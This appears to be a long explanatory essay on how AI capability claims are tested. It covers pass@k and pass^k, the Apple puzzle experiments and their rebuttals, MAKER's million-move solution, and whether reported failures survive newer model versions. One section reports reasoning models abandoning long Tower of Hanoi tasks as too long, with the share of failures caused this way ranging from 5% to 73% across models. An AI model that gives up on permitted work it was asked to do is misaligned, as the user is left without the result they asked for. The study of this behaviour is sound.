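When testers give a model several attempts at each question, they can count how often it succeeds at least once or how often it succeeds every time. The first measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the second is pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

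pass^k = *p*^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 4 | At least one of 20 | All 4 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 88% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 94% | almost 100% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 96% | 82% |

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time will probably look incapable if it gets one attempt, but it will probably succeed at least once if it gets 20. Small error rates matter in long tasks because a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will probably make at least one mistake in 20 steps.

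The formulas apply to a single question, and a benchmark's average success rate isn't enough to work out either measure for the whole benchmark. Suppose model A always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong, while model B has a 50% chance on every question. Both average 50%. With two attempts, A scores 50% on both measures, while B on average gets at least one success on 75% of the questions and two successes on 25%. For two attempts, the measures always add up to twice the average success rate, because 1 − (1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 2*p*. If the average stays the same, a gain on one measure therefore means an equal loss on the other.

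Faghih and colleagues found many real cases like this when they reworded each prompt instead of repeating it. They compared 118 pairs of models whose average success rates were within 2 points. In 53% of the pairs, one model was more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings, while the other was more likely to succeed on all five. On the tool-use test, GPT-5.4 mini led the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B by 9.6 points when all five had to succeed, but trailed it by 6.8 points when one success was enough.

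Rewording a question also tests a model more thoroughly than repeating it. In a smaller experiment on TruthfulQA, Qwen3 8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs when the wording stayed the same and in 17.2% when it changed. Across four models and three benchmarks, five attempts with different wordings were 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points more likely to include at least one success than five attempts with the same wording, and 0.5 to 11.3 points less likely to all succeed. An evaluator who wants to show that a model can't answer a question should therefore spread the attempts over several wordings.

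Allowing many attempts can also make a model look better than it is. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts. At least one success in 20 attempts is good evidence of a capability only if the model is unlikely to guess the answer, as with the product of two 12-digit numbers.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how dependably models answer easy questions, whereas most benchmarks for leading models contain very hard ones. The Google team wrote 544 text and image prompts that most people can solve without special knowledge. One shows a photo of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts form 136 families of four closely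 related versions, and the team tested 18 models on them.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and succeeded at least once in every family. When a model had to succeed on all four counts within a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once in a family and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

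Much of the fall for the best models is what we would expect from requiring four successes in a row. If errors are independent, a model that succeeds 96% of the time has an 85% chance of four straight successes, and one that succeeds 98% of the time has a 92% chance. Kelly and colleagues' results are close to these figures, so the best models seem to make occasional errors across many families rather than fail a few families completely.

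The way the team chose the prompts also affects the scores. They started with 500 prompts, many of them from social media posts about embarrassing AI mistakes, to work out which skills to test. They then wrote new prompts and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. If each model had a 5% error rate on a prompt, the chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts would be 64%, so the filter would keep many prompts that the models nearly always get right. It would also remove most of the prompts that the models never get wrong. The scores therefore show how models do on easy tasks that they sometimes get wrong, and probably understate how reliable they are on everyday questions in general.

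The set of prompts is also likely to change. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models improved significantly on the test in the six months before its launch and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

About 73% of all the wrong answers were on visual perception prompts. Extra reasoning helped much less on these prompts than on those involving text and symbols, presumably because it does little to help a model that has misread the picture. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may still be able to count, so showing that it cannot count requires a test that doesn't depend on seeing the mugs correctly. Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles, where accuracy differed between text and images, raised the same problem.

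### Does "can do it" mean sometimes or dependably?

The five best models succeeded at least once in every family of tasks in Humanity's First Exam, so the exam gives little support to the claim that some of these tasks are beyond them. Some of those successes could be luck, since the number of mugs in a photo is easy to guess, but the colours of five letters in order are hard to guess. The exam does support the claim that most of the 18 models are unreliable at these easy tasks.

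People who say that a model "can't" do something often mean that they can't rely on it to do it. A single clear success refutes the claim that the model can never do the task, but it is almost no evidence that the model is reliable. One failure in ten attempts is evidence that the model is unreliable, but not that it can never do the task.

The right measure depends on whether someone can recognise a good answer. Faghih and colleagues recommend measuring whether a model succeeds at least once if a human, a test suite or another checker can easily catch errors, and whether it succeeds consistently if errors may go unnoticed. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can use a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average, provided that 20 attempts aren't too expensive. A hospital that puts a model's answers straight into patients' records has no such check, so it needs a model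 that succeeds consistently.

Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many times, so the natural measure for safety evaluators is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. But that person may not be able to tell which reply is correct. If a wrong reply would set them back, for example by ruining weeks of laboratory work, a low success rate offers some protection. Pass@k may therefore overstate what the model could help someone do, which makes it the more cautious estimate.

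Harding and Sharadin's definition lies between the two measures, since it requires reliable success under at least one set of conditions. By that standard, a model that succeeds 10% of the time under every prompt lacks the capability, while one that succeeds 95% of the time under one unusual prompt has it. The definition does not say how high the rate has to be, and no single figure would suit both the mathematician and the hospital. A useful claim would give a rate and the conditions, for example "succeeds less than 90% of the time with this prompt and four worked examples".

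Evaluators also need many attempts to show that a model is reliable. If a model answers a question correctly four times out of four, they can be 95% confident only that its success rate on that question is above about 47%. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, they would need 299 correct answers in a row.

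## Did the 2025 puzzle experiments find a limit on reasoning?

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can require hundreds of correct moves in a row. It reported that accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Within days, a critic pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. Apple later revised the paper, and several other groups ran similar experiments.

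### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps without changing the rules. They chose four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another by way of a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.
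- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line that has one empty space. With *n* checkers of each colour this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one top block at a time.

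The team mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. Some experiments also included OpenAI's o3-mini. The team analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude and the DeepSeek models. The models had no tools, because the team wanted to measure reasoning and not just correct answers. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. Solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

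In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks and got almost nothing right beyond that. A model that fails all 25 attempts at one size could still have a success rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence, but the same pattern held across several sizes and models. Ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds failed on the largest.

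Two other results seemed to suggest that the failures were more than ordinary mistakes. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of working as the puzzles grew, but near the size where accuracy collapsed the chains became shorter, although most were far from the token limit. The models also failed at about the same sizes when they were given an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising because carrying out a known method should take much less work than finding one.

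The Tower of Hanoi result is less surprising if the models already knew the method, since a reminder wouldn't help them carry it out more accurately. Shojaee and colleagues replied that Checker Jumping is less familiar and shows the same pattern. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so a model following it still has to search. The Checker Jumping result is therefore weak evidence that models cannot follow a procedure that specifies each move.

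### River crossings with no solution

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus wrote most of it, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant it as a joke. Gary Marcus dismissed it as "error-ridden" in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed out that it still identified real problems in Apple's paper, and quoted Lawsen's later admission that the satire had been hard to tell from serious work.

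Lawsen's strongest objection was to the River Crossing puzzle. With a three-person boat, it has no solution for six or more pairs of actors and agents, but the first version of Apple's paper included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen also claimed that models scored zero for correctly recognising that these cases were impossible, but gave no examples of such answers.

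Apple's revised paper drops these sizes. Shojaee and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds because most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. Claude typically made its first illegal move around the fourth crossing, though it could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river-crossing puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web.

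Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the experiment using only solvable puzzles and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with the two-person boat used in the three-pair puzzle, or with the four-person boat, even with 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but is easy. A four-person boat can repeatedly take two pairs across and bring one pair back, which never breaks the rule because actors and their agents always travel together. With five pairs and a three-person boat, there are very few valid solutions and no such simple pattern. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle requires. Gemini's success with three pairs also shows that not all reasoning models fail at that size.

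Lawsen also objected to the Blocks World prompt, which required the shortest solution although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding one that works, so a model that followed the instructions may have been trying to solve the harder problem. The prompt in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

### Did the models stop too soon?

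Lawsen's second objection was that some answers were too long for the models' token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks require roughly 41,000 tokens and 13 disks require 82,000, so no model could list a 13-disk solution within a 64,000-token limit. But accuracy collapsed near eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. In the first version, Lawsen put the limit at six or seven disks, close to the point of collapse, by assuming that models rewrote all the earlier moves at every step. Readers pointed out that they didn't, and Lawsen accepts in the corrected version that the collapse came well before the limit.

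The corrected version argues instead that models often choose to stop early. Lawsen quotes one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawrence Chan of the research group METR, who reproduced some of Apple's results for the essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, thinks stopping can be sensible. The 15-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, so a model that offers a short program instead of listing them has arguably made a good decision.

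Lawsen asked several models for such a program and reported "very high accuracy" on 15 disks, with answers under 5,000 tokens. But Lawsen gave no success rates and admitted running too few trials for reliable statistics. The program is also a textbook exercise that probably appeared many times in the models' training data. Writing it shows that a model can produce the method, but not that it can carry out thousands of moves itself.

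Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping puzzles with more than 12 disks and reporting where the errors occurred. The first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. These answers went wrong long before they could have run out of space. But the team analysed only answers in the requested format, so its data may leave out cases where a model declined to list the moves.

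Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, tested six reasoning models on puzzles of up to 12 disks, which fit within the models' output limits. They used a panel of language models to classify the failures, and counted those in which a model abandoned the task, writing that it was too long or too complex, separately from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Share of failures in which the model abandoned the task |
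|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% |
| o4-mini | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% |

Lawsen's objection therefore matters most for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models Apple studied most closely. It explains little of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Igbinedion and colleagues also found that models overestimated the length of their answers by about 24% when they expressed doubts about their limits, and underestimated it by about 19% otherwise.

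A model that abandons a task might have failed anyway. To test this, Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions that contained no such doubts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they trained it on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd numbers. With seven disks, the share of answers expressing doubts fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two of 30 puzzles, up from one. Training helped more on a different task, finding the shortest path across a small grid, where the model solved nine of 30, up from one. Stopping early was a cause of failure, but it can't have been the only one in the Tower of Hanoi.

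Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi into stages and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each stage where the last one ended. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Each reply was short, so output length could not have been the problem. The result agrees with Apple's, although with only ten attempts per size, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

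In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 to a simulated puzzle. The models made one move at a time, and the simulator blocked illegal moves and showed the new position. The models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and then repeated the same moves. The study was small, with single runs, two fairly old models and no more than eight disks. The paper also repeats the token calculation that Lawsen had withdrawn, although the models' answers in this study never reached the token limit.

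### How small errors add up

Occasional slips can spoil a long puzzle just as they can spoil a long multiplication. For the Tower of Hanoi, the same formula for independent errors gives these chances of a fully correct solution:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% accuracy per move | 99.99% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
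| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

Even at 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the ten-disk puzzle only 36% of the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so adding a few disks can drop the success rate from high to almost zero even if accuracy per move stays the same.

This also changes how we should interpret Apple's finding that errors come early. If 1% of moves are wrong, the first error comes on average at move 100, whether the full solution has 255 moves or a million. Early errors are good evidence that the models did not run out of space, but they are also what we would expect from a model that makes occasional slips throughout.

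The simple formula doesn't fit all the data, though. A model with 99% accuracy per move would solve five disks only 73% of the time, but Claude was nearly perfect at that size. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that independent errors were a poor fit for their own results too. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up as the text grows, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total passes a threshold. In their formula, accuracy depends on the length of the task *c* and on two numbers estimated from the data: a noise rate *r*, and the number *q* of directions in which errors can plausibly go. When *q* is 2, the formula becomes:

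accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r* × *c*²))

Suppose Raju and Netrapalli's formula and the independent-error formula both give 63% accuracy at 100 moves. At 50 moves, their formula would give 98% and the independent-error formula 80%. At 200 moves, their formula would give 22% and the independent-error formula 40%. Accuracy under their formula stays high for longer and then drops faster, which looks more like the collapse Apple reported.

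Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks relabelled at random so that a memorised solution would not work. The prompt gave a rule for every move: write the move's number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so the model should move the third-smallest disk. The models didn't have to work out a plan, but their accuracy still fell as the number of moves increased, and the formula fitted the decline.

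A good fit doesn't prove the proposed mechanism is right, especially when the formula has two adjustable numbers. The formula failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and worked for that model only when the prompt required a particular method. Still, the experiment shows that accuracy can collapse even when a model is told how to choose each move, so a collapse alone isn't evidence that a model cannot plan.

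Slips don't explain everything either. Claude's first error sometimes came before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, which a constant error rate would not predict. The repeated positions in Su and colleagues' experiment are also hard to explain as slips, since the moves were legal but made no progress. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same thing when they had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro take turns, an approach that worked worse than splitting the puzzle into stages. A model can also make a wrong move either because it chose the wrong disk or because it lost track of the position. *LEAD* (2026) separates these causes by supplying the strategy and requiring the model to write the new position after every move.

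### A million moves without an error

If slips are the main problem, a system that catches them should be able to solve much longer puzzles. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system, MAKER, had solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. It made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small non-reasoning model.

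MAKER sends the model a separate request for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position. Because each request leaves out the rest of the history, the model has little irrelevant text to distract it. In tests of single moves, error rates stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

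The system then asks for the same move several times and compares the replies. It accepts an answer once that answer has *k* more votes than any other. If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case, the accepted move is right with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If *p* is 0.99, then (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, and with *k* = 3 the accepted move is wrong about once in 970,000 times. Over 1,048,575 moves we expect slightly more than one error, so the whole solution is right about 34% of the time. With *k* = 4 the accepted move is wrong about once in 96 million times, and the whole solution is right about 99% of the time.

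| Lead required (*k*) | Whole solution right, if 99% of replies are right | Whole solution right, if 99.9% of replies are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | almost 100% |

Raising the required lead by one vote adds roughly one request per move but cuts the error rate by a factor of 99 or 999. Meyerson and colleagues measured error rates on the order of one in 1,000 for replies of normal length, so they used *k* = 3, which required at least three million replies. Voting helps only if more than half of the replies are right, because otherwise the most common answer will tend to be wrong.

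The formula also assumes that repeated replies to the same question fail independently. If the model gets some positions wrong every time, extra votes won't help. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that was wrong in both. But in the full puzzle a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce such shared errors, the system discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the reasoning in these had often gone wrong.

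MAKER tests whether a model can carry out a strategy given in the prompt. The model doesn't have to decide which legal move leads towards the goal, which is where the models in Su and colleagues' experiment may have gone wrong. However, models can come up with this strategy, since Meyerson and colleagues chose the one that language models most often suggested when asked without help. The researchers also divided the task into single moves themselves, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but may be difficult or impossible for other tasks.

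### Which inability claims survive

The snapshot claim holds for the Tower of Hanoi. The models Apple tested failed to list correct solutions beyond about eight disks in its set-up, and similar experiments found the same with other models from 2025. For River Crossing, the claim holds only for the solvable puzzles. The puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, so the results on them are not evidence of any inability.

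The claim about the models is harder to defend. At eight disks, DeepSeek-R1 failed when it always chose the most likely token but succeeded 18.2% of the time when it picked tokens with some randomness. Shojaee and colleagues ran this comparison to show that random choices didn't cause the collapse. It does show that, but it also shows that the model could sometimes solve a puzzle it appeared unable to solve under the other setting. At larger sizes, nobody has shown the models Apple tested listing a full solution in one reply. But one of them, o3-mini, had the lowest error rate on single moves of the commercial models that Meyerson and colleagues tested, so the same voting method would probably get it through puzzles it failed in Apple's experiment.

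GPT-4.1 mini generated every move in the 20-disk solution, but a program passed the positions along and counted the votes. If we treat that program as part of the test conditions, we should say that the model can solve the puzzle, but if we treat it as part of a larger system, we should say only that the system can.

Apple's broadest conclusion was that reasoning models as a kind fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond some level of complexity. The simplest version of this claim, that accuracy must collapse as puzzles grow, is false, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved River Crossing puzzles with 100 pairs. The Tower of Hanoi results don't establish a fixed limit either. In Raju and Netrapalli's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro remained accurate on much longer tasks than Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek R1, so the point of failure depends on a model's error rate.

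There is good evidence for the narrower claim that any model that makes occasional errors and doesn't correct them will fail if the task is long enough. The same would be true of a person writing out 1,023 moves by hand, though Shojaee and colleagues did not test people. This claim concerns reliability in long, exact work, and is little evidence of whether a model can understand a problem or find a method. The evidence supports the revised paper's statement that reasoning models have "limitations in exact computation" much better than its statement about barriers to general reasoning.

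MAKER refutes the system claim for the Tower of Hanoi, at least when the system's designers supply the strategy. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so the results don't show how many disks 2026 models can manage in a single reply. A higher number would be further evidence against a fixed limit, but errors would still accumulate. Even 99.99% accuracy per move gives only a 66% chance of solving 12 disks.

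## Do findings of failure survive the next model version?

The puzzle experiments tested models from 2025, and developers have released newer versions since. Some well-known failures disappeared within months of publication. Others have lasted through several versions, and some newer versions have scored worse than the ones they replaced.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam were low in large part because of how Phan and colleagues chose the questions. They tested each submission on several leading models of late 2024. They kept a question with an exact answer only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Experts tried more than 70,000 times to submit a question, and about 13,000 submissions passed this test and went on to human review.

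This kind of filter can make a later model look better than it is. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, model A can answer half of them, and the makers keep the 500 that it fails. Model A scores zero. Model B can also answer half of the original 1,000, but its half is unrelated to model A's. It will answer about 250 of the 500 correctly, or 50%, although the two models are equally good. Real models answer many of the same questions correctly, so the effect is smaller, but scores on a filtered test will probably rise somewhat even without progress. Phan and colleagues warned against reading much into small differences near zero, and thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025.

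The best score on the full exam in their early-2025 paper was 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are not directly comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and the 2025 models could not. The closest match to the 2025 conditions is the 68% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored without tools on the refined version, HLE-Diamond, though that version has fewer questions and probably fewer faulty ones. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal reasoning, also lists scores that Artificial Analysis measured on the exam's text-only questions.

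| Model | Version of the exam | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in early 2025 | Full set | No tools | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | Reasoning off | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Text only | Low reasoning setting | 30.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text only | Highest reasoning setting | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HLE-Diamond | No tools | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Humanity's Last Exam | Tools allowed | 74.2% |

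Neither the filter nor the tools can explain most of the rise. But with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored only slightly higher than the best model of early 2025, so an evaluator who chose settings carelessly could have missed most of the progress.

### Olympiad proofs

For their paper *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested leading reasoning models in March 2025 on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of the problems' release. Human experts marked the full proofs. Most of the models scored under 5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released that month, scored about 25%. *Proof or Bluff?* concluded that current language models were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning.

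That July, unreleased models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points out of 42, six short of a bronze medal. In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the company's AI, Claude, had helped to find. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

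*Proof or Bluff?* was a good test. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised them, and experts read every proof, so the failures were not caused by an overly strict marking program. Its result is still a correct record of what the public models of spring 2025 did, but it was a poor guide to what the next models would do, even four months later. Anyone who quoted it in August 2025 as evidence about AI in general would already have been wrong.

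### Planning

PlanBench tests whether a model can find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Many of its items are Blocks World puzzles. Another set disguises the same puzzles by replacing the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) compared ordinary language models with o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model on the plain puzzles, solved 62.6% of them, and no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, but only about 24% of plain puzzles that needed at least 20 moves.

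The ordinary models did worse on disguised puzzles than on plain ones, which is good evidence that they relied on familiar words. The claim that language models cannot plan is harder to assess after o1, because the paper treats reasoning models as a separate class. If they count as language models, o1-preview's results refute the strong form of the claim. Otherwise, the claim stands but covers few of the leading models people now use.

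The limit is narrower in more recent tests. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa and colleagues tested three models on tasks from a planning competition. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the names still lowered all three models' scores, though less than it had for earlier models. These tasks differ from PlanBench's, so the results don't extend its score history, but they show that a model can now plan well on problems with familiar names.

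### When a newer version scores worse

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (July 2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two snapshots of GPT-4 whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. The March snapshot answered 97.6% correctly and the June snapshot 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had lost the ability to recognise primes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. They gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March snapshot almost always answered "prime", and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". On a test made only of primes, a model that always says "prime" scores 100% and one that always says "composite" scores zero, although neither can tell the difference. The drop in score therefore came from a change in the model's usual answer rather than a loss of skill.

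Chen and colleagues then revised their paper and added composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that nearly always gives the same answer would be expected to score about 51% on a balanced set of questions. The March score is too high for that, so the earlier snapshot could probably tell some primes from composites, at least in this set-up. The revised paper attributes part of the fall to the June snapshot's weaker response to the instruction to think step by step, so a different prompt might have recovered some of the loss.

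The same study reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. The June snapshot had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the grading program tried to run those marks as code. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the drop did not show whether the code was correct.

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, found a similar change in behaviour in a security task. They repeated an experiment that had used a model identified only as "GPT-4" to detect hateful tweets, testing three snapshots from the GPT-4 series. The June 2023 snapshot caught 82% of the hateful tweets, the January 2024 preview caught 41%, and GPT-4.1 caught 62%. But 96% of the tweets that the January 2024 preview labelled hateful were hateful, compared with 87% for the June 2023 snapshot. The newer models' explanations suggested that they applied a stricter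 definition of hate. In one case, GPT-4.1 recognised an insult but classed it as toxic rather than hateful. Evertz and colleagues think a more specific prompt could probably adjust this.

### Prompts that stop helping

A test that reuses an old prompt may understate what a new model can do if the best prompt changes between versions. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested five ways of asking for Python functions on three pairs of older and newer models. Each model had three attempts at each function, and 195 functions remained after the researchers removed faulty tasks and unusable replies.

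Two worked examples raised the number of functions that GPT-3.5 Turbo got right by about 10% on average. For GPT-4o the gain was about 3%, or between one and four functions per run, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Telling the models to think step by step slightly lowered the average for both. In 2022 the same kind of instruction greatly helped an earlier OpenAI model with word problems, though it may affect word problems and programming differently.

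Not every technique aged in this way. Adding wrong explanations next to the right ones for contrast still improved GPT-4o's results by about 9%. Worked examples made Qwen2 slightly worse but Qwen2.5 slightly better. The third pair compares a small Mistral model with one of 123 billion parameters, so its results mix the effects of age and size. Rudyk and colleagues chose only models trained on data from before February 2024 to reduce the chance that the tasks were in the training data, so their results do not cover recent reasoning models.

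They also repeated part of an earlier study with a model of the same name. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 47.7% of these 195 tasks in the original study and 42.3% in theirs. The cause is unclear, but the difference is larger than many of the gains people report from changing the prompt.

### Choosing the right version of a law

In Huang and colleagues' own test, the failure has lasted. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws on 1 January 2021. Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened, with some exceptions, so a 2023 judgment about a 2016 guarantee may depend on the old law. The team collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, and compared the provisions the models chose with those the court had cited.

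The score is the number of provisions that the model and the court both cite in the same version, divided by the total number of provisions that either cites. If each cites three provisions and they agree on two, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. A model can lose marks for citing an extra provision even if it always chooses the right version of the law.

All nine models in the main experiment scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Between 69% and 94% of their errors, depending on the model, came from applying the new law where the old one governed. The team then ran GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models, and every one of them still did worse on old-law cases at every setting:

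| Model and reasoning setting | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 0.237 | 0.701 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 0.366 | 0.710 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest | 0.014 | 0.820 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 0.323 | 0.717 |

The gap between new-law and old-law scores narrowed in both model families. Some of the change for Claude Opus came from a lower score on new-law cases, so the newer model may just be choosing the new law less often. More reasoning did not fix the problem either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.406 on old-law cases at its low reasoning setting and 0.329 at its highest.

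Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure, at least in the nine main models. When Huang and colleagues asked them which law a provision came from, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about when each law applies. A reminder to consider the timing of events and whether a law applies to the past raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 0.135 to 0.474 and GPT-5.4's from 0.237 to 0.416, both at their high settings. The reminder gave no rule for choosing between versions, so these two models could evidently do the task better than their ordinary answers suggested.

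Claude Opus 4.6 rose only to 0.113 with the reminder, so the same explanation fits it less well. The team did not try the reminder on the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models. Those models still show the gap under the ordinary prompt, but it is unclear how much of it a better prompt would remove.

### Screening papers for reviews

Researchers writing a systematic review try to find every study on a question, and they first screen thousands of papers by title and abstract. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with seven older ones on 1,726 papers from 24 published reviews. They measured agreement with the original reviewers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

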